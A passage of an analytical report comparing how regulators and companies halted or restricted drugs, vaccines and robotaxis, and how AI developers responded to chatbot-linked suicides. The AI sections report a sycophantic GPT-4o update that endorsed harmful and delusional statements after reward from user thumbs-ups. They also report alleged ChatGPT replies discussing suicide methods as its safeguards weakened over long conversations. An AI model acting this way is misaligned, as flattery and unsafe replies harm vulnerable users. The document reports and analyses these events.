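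The low platelets were better evidence, because clots in these veins do not usually come with low platelets and the background rates covered clots of every kind. A Finnish study of hospital records, *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, put the normal rate of the combination at 0.18 cases per million people every 28 days. At that rate, a group the size of the vaccinated women would have about a quarter of one case. There were no reports of the combination after 182 million doses of the two other US vaccines, which used a different technology. European regulators were seeing it after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which, like Janssen's, used a modified adenovirus. Five of the six women had been tested for an antibody linked to a known clotting disorder, and all five were positive.

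On 13 April the CDC and the FDA recommended a pause, both as a precaution and to warn doctors about treatment (Schuchat and Marks, 2021, *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*). Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous for these patients. Four of the six had already received it, according to Shimabukuro's figures. A pause would get doctors' attention faster than an ordinary notice, and it could save people who had already been vaccinated.

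Amesh Adalja, a health security scholar at Johns Hopkins, criticized the pause, telling Healio that it would lead to cancelled appointments and turn the vaccine into a second-tier product, although its benefits strongly outweighed its risks. At the advisers' meeting the next day, Nirav Shah asked the committee to decide what would justify lifting the pause before extending it. Drug Discovery & Development's *Vaccine panel postpones vote on J&J COVID-19 vaccine clot connection* also quoted Grace Lee, a committee member, who wanted estimates of the risk by age and sex first.

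Ten days after the pause began, the committee had those estimates. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 confirmed cases in 7.98 million doses, including three deaths. The rate was 7 cases per million doses among women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million among older women. No cases had occurred in men since the vaccine's launch. By one model's estimate, resuming vaccination at half the earlier pace would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths from COVID-19 over six months and cause 26 clotting cases.

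The officials lifted the pause without changing the vaccine, because they could now estimate the risk, show that it was small compared with the benefit, and tell doctors how to treat the side effect. The FDA added a warning to its fact sheets and kept the vaccine available to all adults.

The case was much weaker for younger women. Among those aged 18 to 49, MacNeil and colleagues estimated that a million doses would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths in a month, and cause seven clotting cases. The estimate compared the Janssen vaccine with no vaccine, although most Americans could soon choose another. The committee voted 10 to 4, and the dissenters said they wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

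Later figures support the dissenters. By March 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases (3.23 per million doses), nine of them fatal. In May it limited the vaccine mainly to people who could not take another one or would otherwise go unvaccinated. Its reasons, reproduced by HSToday, were that the rate had not fallen appreciably despite the warning, that nobody knew who was at risk, and that patients could deteriorate quickly even with prompt treatment.

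### When the maker refused to stop

The FDA can order a medicine off the market, but the formal process can take months or years. The agency usually makes an informal request instead, and companies almost always agree, according to the Associated Press' *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure*. Sarepta Therapeutics declined such a request in July 2025.

Sarepta makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that wastes the muscles. Patients receive it in a single infusion, which uses a virus to carry a gene into the body, so a patient who reacts badly cannot stop taking it. In March and June, Sarepta announced the deaths of two patients who could no longer walk, both from acute liver failure. In June it stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who could not walk.

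A third patient, a 51-year-old man, died in a trial of SRP-9004, another Sarepta gene therapy. Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter 7.18.2025* (2025) stated that the company told the FDA of his life-threatening condition on 20 June and of his death on 3 July. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure* reported that the public learned of the death from the media on 17 July. The next day, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The FDA had known about the death for 15 days, so the publicity may have influenced the timing.

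The FDA and Sarepta disagreed about whether the third death was relevant to Elevidys. The FDA counted it because Elevidys and SRP-9004 used the same type of virus. Sarepta objected that SRP-9004 was for a different disease, used a different dose and was made by a different process. The argument was like one over whether findings about an engine mount on one aircraft apply to a similar mount on another. AI companies could have the same argument if a death followed conversations with one of several products built on the same model.

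Sarepta refused the request, saying it saw "no new or changed safety signals" among patients who could still walk (Myshko, 2025, *FDA Wants Elevidys Off the Market. Sarepta Said No*). The FDA used the powers it could exercise at once, halting Sarepta's trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy and revoking a designation it had granted to the company's virus technology. Three days later, Sarepta agreed to pause all US shipments from the end of the following day (Sarepta, 2025). An analyst quoted by the Associated Press thought holding out would have irreparably damaged Sarepta's relationship with the FDA.

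The full pause lasted less than a week. On 28 July the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk, after investigators concluded that Elevidys had not caused the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) noted that the hold continued for other patients. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* called the change a scientific "head-scratcher" because the FDA's announcement addressed the Brazilian case but not the three deaths that had led to the pause.

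The criticism is fair, though the result can be defended. All three deaths were among patients who could not walk, and the evidence that Elevidys helped those patients was also weaker, because the FDA had approved it for them on the condition that a later trial confirm the benefit. On the day of its request, the FDA had already told Sarepta that it should limit Elevidys to patients who could walk, so a narrower measure was available from the start.

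In November 2025 the FDA made that limit permanent in the prescribing information and added a boxed warning about fatal liver injury. Patients now need weekly liver tests for three months after the infusion, and Sarepta must follow about 200 of them for at least a year, according to epocrates' *FDA adds boxed warning to Elevidys, limits use to ambulatory DMD patients*.

### Returning with the risk still present

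Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is a drug for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Given alone, it cut the risk of relapses by 66% compared with a placebo, according to the FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)*.

On 18 February 2005, Biogen Idec, the manufacturer of natalizumab, told the FDA about two trial patients with progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or severely disables. One had died. Ten days later, with the FDA's agreement, the company suspended sales and stopped giving the drug in trials. Doctors soon identified a third case, also fatal, in a patient who had taken natalizumab for Crohn's disease.

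Two cases were enough to suspend natalizumab because the expected number was practically zero. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* explained that PML virtually never occurs in people with normal immune systems, and that doctors had not known it to occur in people with multiple sclerosis. Natalizumab also acts on the immune system, so it could plausibly have caused the infection. The FDA still said it did not know whether the drug was the cause. It worried that other patients might already have the infection without symptoms.

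Counting everyone who had received natalizumab understated the risk to long-term users. More than 8,000 people had taken the drug, so two cases suggested a rate of one in 4,000. But most had received only a few doses, and both patients had been taking it for more than two years. Only about 1,100 people had taken it for that long in trials, so the rate among them was closer to one in 550. A developer that divides one death by all of its chatbot's users could similarly underestimate the risk if the danger is concentrated among people who talk to it for hours a day.

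Investigators then examined the people who had already taken the drug. NIH's *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006) reported no further infections in a study of more than 3,000 of them. An FDA advisory committee voted unanimously for the drug's return, which the agency allowed in June 2006. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* described the drug as about twice as effective at preventing relapses as the alternatives.

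Nobody had found a way to prevent the infection, treat it or predict who would get it. The FDA acknowledged that there would be more deaths, FDAnews (2006) reported. It relied instead on a programme called TOUCH, with these conditions:

- Doctors could prescribe natalizumab only to patients who had not done well on other treatments or could not tolerate them, and could not combine it with other drugs that alter the immune system.
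- Every prescriber, pharmacy, infusion centre and patient had to register.
- Each patient needed a brain scan before starting, so that doctors could later tell the infection from the disease.
- Doctors had to check patients after three months, after six, and every six months from then on.

One of these conditions rested on the FDA's hope that natalizumab might be less dangerous alone, because the first two patients had also been taking another drug, Avonex. That hope proved wrong in August 2008, when the FDA announced two cases in Europe among patients who were taking no other drug for their multiple sclerosis. Natalizumab stayed on sale after the alert, which appears in the FDA's *Historical Information on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* (2006).

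Biogen's *European Union Risk Management Plan for Tysabri (natalizumab)* counts 839 confirmed infections worldwide between the drug's return and August 2020, 205 of them fatal. Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024) reports 246 US cases by 2023, or 2.1 for every 1,000 people treated. That rate is about eight times the crude rate when the company suspended sales, largely because patients have taken the drug for longer.

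Regulators accept this because the disease is also severe. According to research cited in the risk plan, about half of patients with relapsing multiple sclerosis who go without effective treatment cannot walk unaided within 15 years of diagnosis. The company that sells the drug wrote the plan, but the FDA's advisers had reached a similar judgement in 2006.

Since natalizumab returned, monitoring has also produced a way to identify patients at higher risk. The infection comes from a common virus, and a blood test can show whether a patient has antibodies to it. In one study of more than 24,000 patients, 4.67 per 1,000 of those with antibodies developed the infection, compared with 0.17 per 1,000 of those without. Doctors can now steer high-risk patients to other drugs or scan them more often. The American rate rose until 2015 and has been stable since 2016. The researchers, who work for Biogen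 and a statistics company, attribute the levelling off to better selection of patients. Early detection probably helps too. When doctors found the infection before symptoms appeared, 92% of patients survived, compared with 73% of the others, though part of that gap may be because the first group was healthier.

"Safe to return" therefore meant that the FDA knew about the risk, limited the drug to patients with more to gain, and had a way to catch new cases. Elevidys returned on similar terms. Janssen's vaccine returned with a warning and continued monitoring, but the FDA didn't limit it to a narrower group until a year later.

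An AI developer could likewise return a model to service with a fault it had measured but not removed, but the natalizumab conditions would be hard to copy. TOUCH works because patients can get the drug only through a registered doctor, who knows the diagnosis and sees them again after three months. A chatbot company may know only a user's email address, and a user it cuts off can open another account or switch to a different product that runs on the same model.

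## How car recalls work, and when robotaxis were stopped

A recall is a formal declaration that a product has a safety defect, and it obliges the manufacturer to provide a remedy, which for cars is usually a free repair. In almost all car recalls, owners can keep driving until the repair, and many never bring the car in. Carmakers issue hundreds of recalls a year in the United States, covering tens of millions of vehicles.

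Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are easier to stop because the company that owns the cars also controls their software. It can halt its fleet within hours, much as an AI developer can stop serving a hosted model. The software also learns partly from data, and its engineers cannot list in advance everything it will do. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), stopped its whole driverless fleet in 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has dealt with its faults in 2026 by limiting where and when its cars drive.

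### What counts as a defect

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety in the United States. Under a federal law dating from 1966, a manufacturer must recall a vehicle that doesn't meet a federal safety standard or has a safety-related defect. The law defines safety as protecting the public against an unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in an accident. A defect can be in a vehicle's components, construction or performance, so the term is broad enough to include software defects.

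Courts had to work out what makes a risk unreasonable. In 1975, in a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government must show a significant number of failures. Any number that is more than trivial can be enough, depending on how often the part fails and how much harm a failure can do. In 1977, in a case about a steering part on old Cadillacs, the same court rejected GM's argument that the risk was acceptable because few people had been hurt. Congress wanted to prevent injuries, so NHTSA does not have to wait for them to happen.

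A dangerous fault therefore triggers a car recall, whether or not anyone has died. The word "unreasonable" leaves some room to weigh the danger against the cost of removing it. But NHTSA does not weigh the good and harm done by the product as a whole, as the FDA does with medicines, so a carmaker cannot excuse faulty brakes by showing that its cars are safer than average.

### Five working days to report

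Under Part 573 of the federal vehicle safety rules, a manufacturer must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that one exists. The report identifies the vehicles, describes the defect and the risk, and gives a chronology of how the company found out. It also describes the remedy, which the company can add later if it doesn't have one yet.

The five-day deadline runs from the company's decision, not from the injury, so a company can investigate for weeks before it has to report anything. People at GM knew about faulty ignition switches for roughly a decade before the company recalled the cars in 2014. GM paid a $35 million civil penalty for reporting late, the maximum at the time. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

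Most recalls are voluntary, meaning the manufacturer files before NHTSA orders it to. The agency's investigators can pressure a company by opening a preliminary evaluation and then a more detailed engineering analysis. If the company still refuses, NHTSA can hold a public meeting and order a recall, though it seldom does, and the company can fight the order in court.

NHTSA also issues no licence that it could revoke. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and sell them without the prior approval that aircraft and medicines need. AI developers in the United States have mostly launched models without prior approval too. In California, however, a robotaxi company needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can suspend those permits immediately.

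### Recalls, sale bans and "do not drive" warnings

People often use "recall" to mean that a product has gone off the market, but for cars these are separate measures.

| Measure | Who has to act | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The manufacturer, which must notify owners and provide a remedy | Nothing by itself |
| Ban on selling unrepaired new cars | Dealers | Sales and leases of affected new cars until the repair |
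| "Do not drive" warning | Owners, who can ignore it | Driving, if owners comply |

The sale ban is the closest legal match to a stop-ship. Once a manufacturer notifies its dealers of a defect, federal law bars them from selling or leasing an affected new car until they repair it. The ban doesn't cover cars that customers already own, and dealers can generally still sell used cars with an unrepaired defect. An AI developer could copy the ban by refusing new sign-ups after a death, but that would not protect people who already talk to the model for hours a day.

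A "do not drive" warning is for defects so dangerous that owners should not keep driving while they wait for a repair. In 2016 NHTSA told the owners of about 313,000 older Hondas and Acuras to drive them only to a dealer. Tests had shown that as many as half of the airbag inflators in those cars could rupture in a crash and spray metal fragments at the people inside. The agency could only urge owners to comply.

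A robotaxi company has no dealers who must stop selling and no owners to warn, and it can install the remedy itself, so a recall consists of a public report and a software update. The safety of other road users depends on whether the company stops the cars until the update is ready.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car's software misread the collision as a side impact and started to pull over out of traffic instead of staying put, with the woman still in front of the car. It dragged her about 20 feet (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). She survived with serious injuries.

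A human caused the first collision, and a human driver in the robotaxi's place might not have avoided the second, but Cruise's software was at fault for the dragging.

Cruise met officials from NHTSA, the DMV and the city the next day. Its staff did not mention the dragging. They played a video that included it, but connection trouble kept some officials from seeing that part, according to findings Cruise later published, quoted in SFist (2024). Cruise's first public accounts also left out the dragging. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* recounted that the company was preoccupied with correcting early news reports that its car had caused the crash, and did not update its press statement once it knew more.

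The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless fleet nationwide but kept its human-supervised test cars on the road.

Cruise had meanwhile spent three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out whether the same thing could happen again. It finished on 23 October, the day before the suspension. On 7 November it recalled 950 driverless systems and reported that all of them had the defect because they ran the same software. It had already installed an update in the supervised cars, and it promised to install it in the others before they drove again. It told NHTSA that the update would have kept the car where it was on 2 October.

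Cruise also estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles by then, so the estimate implies an expected 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions. One collision is not enough to tell whether Cruise was unlucky or the estimate was optimistic.

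A rate that low can still matter to a growing company. If 950 cars each drove 40,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 38 million miles, and the estimate would imply between one such collision every two and a half years and nearly four a year. For comparison, about one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven, from all causes.

Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again. Its chief executive and chief product officer resigned in November 2023, and in December it laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. It had lost more than $700 million in the third quarter of 2023, before the halt took full effect, according to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Recalling 950 Driverless Cars After Pedestrian Dragged in Crash* (2023). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would need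 and the growing competition.

NHTSA closed its investigation the following month, partly because Cruise had no cars left on public roads. Investigators had reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), five of those were collisions, three of them with injuries, and the Cruise car had tried to avoid the pedestrian every time.

### The injury or the concealment

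Cruise's cars kept driving for three weeks after the crash, so the injury alone did not bring an immediate halt. But the DMV did not know about the dragging at first, and it acted 11 days after receiving the full video.

In its suspension order, the DMV found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's record also counted against it. In August 2023, the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine, and on 16 October NHTSA had opened its investigation into how the cars behaved around pedestrians.

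Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise paid to investigate, blamed the suspension mostly on the company's own conduct and criticised its "us versus them" attitude to regulators. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead officials. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over crash reports that left out the dragging.

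A short pause until the software update was ready would have been reasonable even if Cruise had told officials everything on the first day. Every car shared a software fault that could kill someone, and for five weeks Cruise had no recall in place to deal with it. The FAA has grounded aircraft for less. SiliconANGLE went too far in arguing that one accident alone should not have been enough to suspend operations.

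Cruise's concealment better explains why the halt lasted so long. The repair was ready by 7 November, and an honest company could have asked to return within weeks. Cruise had to convince officials to trust its test results after they had learned that its account of the crash was incomplete. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if it gave a regulator a chat log without the worst messages and then offered its own tests as proof that it had fixed the model.

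### A death in Arizona and a child in Santa Monica

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Within about a day, before investigators had explained the crash, Uber suspended its road tests in all four cities where it ran them. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state eight days after the crash.

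The NTSB found that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off when the computer was driving. The employee who was supposed to take over was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

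Uber resumed tests on public roads in Pittsburgh nine months later, at low speed and with two employees in each car. It sold the self-driving unit in 2020. One death was enough to bring about a full halt, without any dispute about concealment. The halt also had few drawbacks, because no paying passengers relied on the test cars. Uber's decision was therefore closer to holding back an unreleased model than to switching off a popular one.

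Waymo kept its service running after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off, within two blocks of an elementary school, and had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report on 28 January, when the agency opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026).

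Investigators want to know whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school, with children and a crossing guard nearby, and what it did after the impact. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child, and estimates from its own model that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. Even if that is right, a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 miles per hour past double-parked cars at drop-off time. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that NHTSA and the NTSB were both still investigating in November.

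Nobody ordered a halt, probably mainly because the injury was much less serious than in San Francisco. The Santa Monica car also had no obvious malfunction. It may have done what Waymo designed it to do, in which case investigators have to judge the design. Cruise's car, by contrast, made a specific mistake after it had stopped, and engineers could reproduce it in a simulator. Waymo had also reported the collision promptly, so regulators had no reason to think it was hiding a worse one.

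### Restrictions while the repair is unfinished

Waymo filed two recalls in spring 2026 before it had a remedy for either fault, and both times it had already restricted its cars.

The first followed a single event in which nobody was in the car. On 20 April, a Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and kept going. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop sending its cars to faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, as Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

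NHTSA received Waymo's report on 1 May, the fifth working day after the decision. In its reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (NHTSA, 2026), the agency noted that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and told the company to amend the report once it had one. The agency did not order the cars off the road in the meantime.

The second recall was about freeway driving, which Waymo had begun offering to passengers only in November 2025. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active roadworks. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

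Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that the company decides separately whether to restrict its cars and whether they have a defect. A field safety committee can restrict the cars within a day. A separate safety board decides whether there is a defect to report, and in this case it asked for more information and took until 8 June. The cars were off the freeways for almost three weeks before Waymo decided that there was a defect. An AI developer could separate these decisions too, so that staff can limit a model straight after a death without first agreeing that it is defective.

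NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that Waymo reported the freeway defect on 12 June, while the remedy was still under development. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, stop them from swerving into a zone to avoid another hazard, and make them slow down if they might already be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June all 3,871 affected vehicles had the update.

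Restrictions like these work when the company can tell where the danger is. Waymo knows which roads are freeways and can follow the weather forecast, and its cars can take slower streets. It is harder for a chatbot company to restrict only the dangerous uses, because a conversation about homework can turn into one about suicide.

### The freeway fault returns

Waymo's cars were driving into closed freeway lanes again by October. The company's new recall report, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), lists at least eight events between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed off with cones.

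On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department cited three cars that had entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another that tried to get past highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the department also noted these incidents came after the restrictions and repairs that followed the May events.

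Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere else. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 service areas. Its cars kept running on ordinary streets.

California restricted Waymo's cars for a fault that sent them into closed lanes but had injured no one, yet left them in service after one hit a child. The fault had recurred after a repair, it put road workers at risk, and officials could identify a limited use to prohibit. Waymo's wider safety record did not prevent the ban. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026) cites the company's claim that its cars have one-thirteenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, over more than 170 million miles. Even if that is accurate, workers in closed lanes would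 still be at risk from this fault.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One dealt with cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo had finished the update for it before filing. The other dealt with closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

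The June repair did not end the problem. It may have reduced the problem, but the published counts are not enough to tell, because they omit the freeway miles driven in each period. The two recalls also cover somewhat different vehicles, since the June one applied only to Waymo's fifth-generation system and the November one includes the sixth.

Waymo had tried three times to fix how its cars handled closures. Cars entered construction zones about a month after the April changes, about three months after freeway driving resumed in June, and three days after the November update. The situations differed, involving ramp signs in Phoenix and gaps between cones in the Bay Area, so each fix may have worked for the situation that prompted it but not for the next one. NHTSA is also examining whether Waymo's earlier remedy for its cars passing stopped school buses worked.

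In an ordinary recall, replacing a cracked part usually fixes the defect in that car. Waymo had installed its remedy, a software update, in every affected vehicle by 29 June, but that did not guarantee that the cars would recognise the next closed lane. In its statement, the DMV said that its ban will last until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions", but it did not specify a test the cars must pass or a number of miles they must drive without entering another closed lane.

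## What AI companies have done after severe harm

The two best-known deaths that families have blamed on a chatbot are those of Sewell Setzer III in February 2024 and Adam Raine in April 2025. No regulator ordered a halt after either death, and both companies kept their models running while they added safeguards. Character.AI, whose chatbots Setzer had used, barred minors from open-ended chat 21 months after he died. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Raine had used, from ChatGPT ten months after he died, but gave reasons other than his death.

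Developers have often acted faster when nobody had died than after a death. Google withdrew a model from one of its products within hours of a senator's complaint, and an American charity switched off a chatbot the day after a user published its bad advice.

### The update that OpenAI rolled back

OpenAI can replace a faulty model within days. In April 2025, it finished rolling back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o about four days after releasing it to everyone. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model endorsing harmful and delusional statements.

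The fault arose partly because OpenAI had started rewarding the model in training for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but it scored well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released it because of those results and later called that the wrong decision.

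The rollback was easy because engineers knew when the fault began and had the previous version ready. It also helped that they could see the problem in ordinary use, so nobody had to prove that it had harmed a particular person.

### Adam Raine's death

Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update played no part in his death. The rollback restored the previous version, which he had probably been using in his last days.

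Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 over their son's suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family, discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help him write a suicide note. No court has ruled on whether ChatGPT caused his death.

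The figures in the Raine case are relevant to what OpenAI could have known. Fortune (2025) reported that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations with ChatGPT, which mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content.

So the company's computers held evidence of danger before he died, but that does not mean any employee had seen it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the lawsuit, explained that a small team reviewed conversations in which users planned to hurt others. The team could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not describe a similar review for users who might hurt themselves, and it did not refer those cases to the police, citing privacy.

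The lawsuit came 137 days after the death. OpenAI's managers must have learned of the case by that date, and it is the fairest point from which to measure how quickly they responded.

### Safeguards added while GPT-4o kept running

By then OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT once, for commercial reasons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users objected. A few weeks before the lawsuit, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

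In its post on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give someone a suicide hotline when they first mentioned suicide, but after many messages give an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI also said that its filters had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

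That was a fault in the product, and any user who talked for long enough could meet it. OpenAI left ChatGPT running and made these changes:

- On 2 September 2025 it set out a 120-day plan. It would soon begin passing some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower model that followed safety rules more reliably. This would happen whichever model the user had picked.
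- On 29 September it introduced parental controls. A parent could link accounts with a child aged 13 or over, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress.
- In October it announced an update to ChatGPT's default model, which by its own measurements gave fewer poor answers in sensitive conversations.
- In February 2026 it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact to receive alerts about them. It was also developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.
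- In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

The rerouting described in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) effectively restricted GPT-4o by removing it from some of the conversations where it was most dangerous. But it worked only if the software detected the user's distress, and OpenAI had just admitted that its filters could underestimate the severity of content.

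The parental controls covered fewer users. They could help teenagers whose parents knew about the chatbot and had linked the accounts, but not adults or teenagers who used ChatGPT without their parents' knowledge.

There was a reasonable argument for leaving ChatGPT as a whole running. Hundreds of millions of people used it, and OpenAI had not said that the weakness in long conversations was confined to one model. The argument for keeping GPT-4o was much weaker, because it was no longer the default and OpenAI said that its replacement handled mental health emergencies better. Some users were distressed when they did lose GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Removing it would have taken away a model that users liked, but they would still have had a working chatbot.

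### OpenAI's answer in court

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* covers the reply to the Raine family that OpenAI filed on 25 November.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. Its lawyers said he had told the chatbot that his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. According to the filing, ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. He had also told it that people in his life had ignored him when he reached out to them.

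The company argued that Raine was partly responsible because he had tried to get around the safeguards and had not followed warnings. In a passage that Futurism quoted, the company's lawyers attributed the harm partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

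OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats without the necessary context. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

Both sides' main factual claims could be true. A model that gives the right answer 100 times can still give a dangerous one, and OpenAI itself had described safeguards that worked early in a conversation and failed later. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to tell how much difference ChatGPT made, but they do not show that its replies were safe for someone in his condition.

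In its filing, OpenAI also blamed "the failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". That argument also applies to OpenAI, whose systems had flagged hundreds of his messages.

The number of cases has kept growing. In February 2026 a court combined several of them into a single California proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). On 14 October eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits that share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had already sued in June and has asked for an injunction.

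Eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it protects young people better than many competing products do, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

Two days after the states sued, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December that the families were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

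### Why OpenAI retired GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month: only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and newer models offered the warmth and creative help that had led people to ask for it back.

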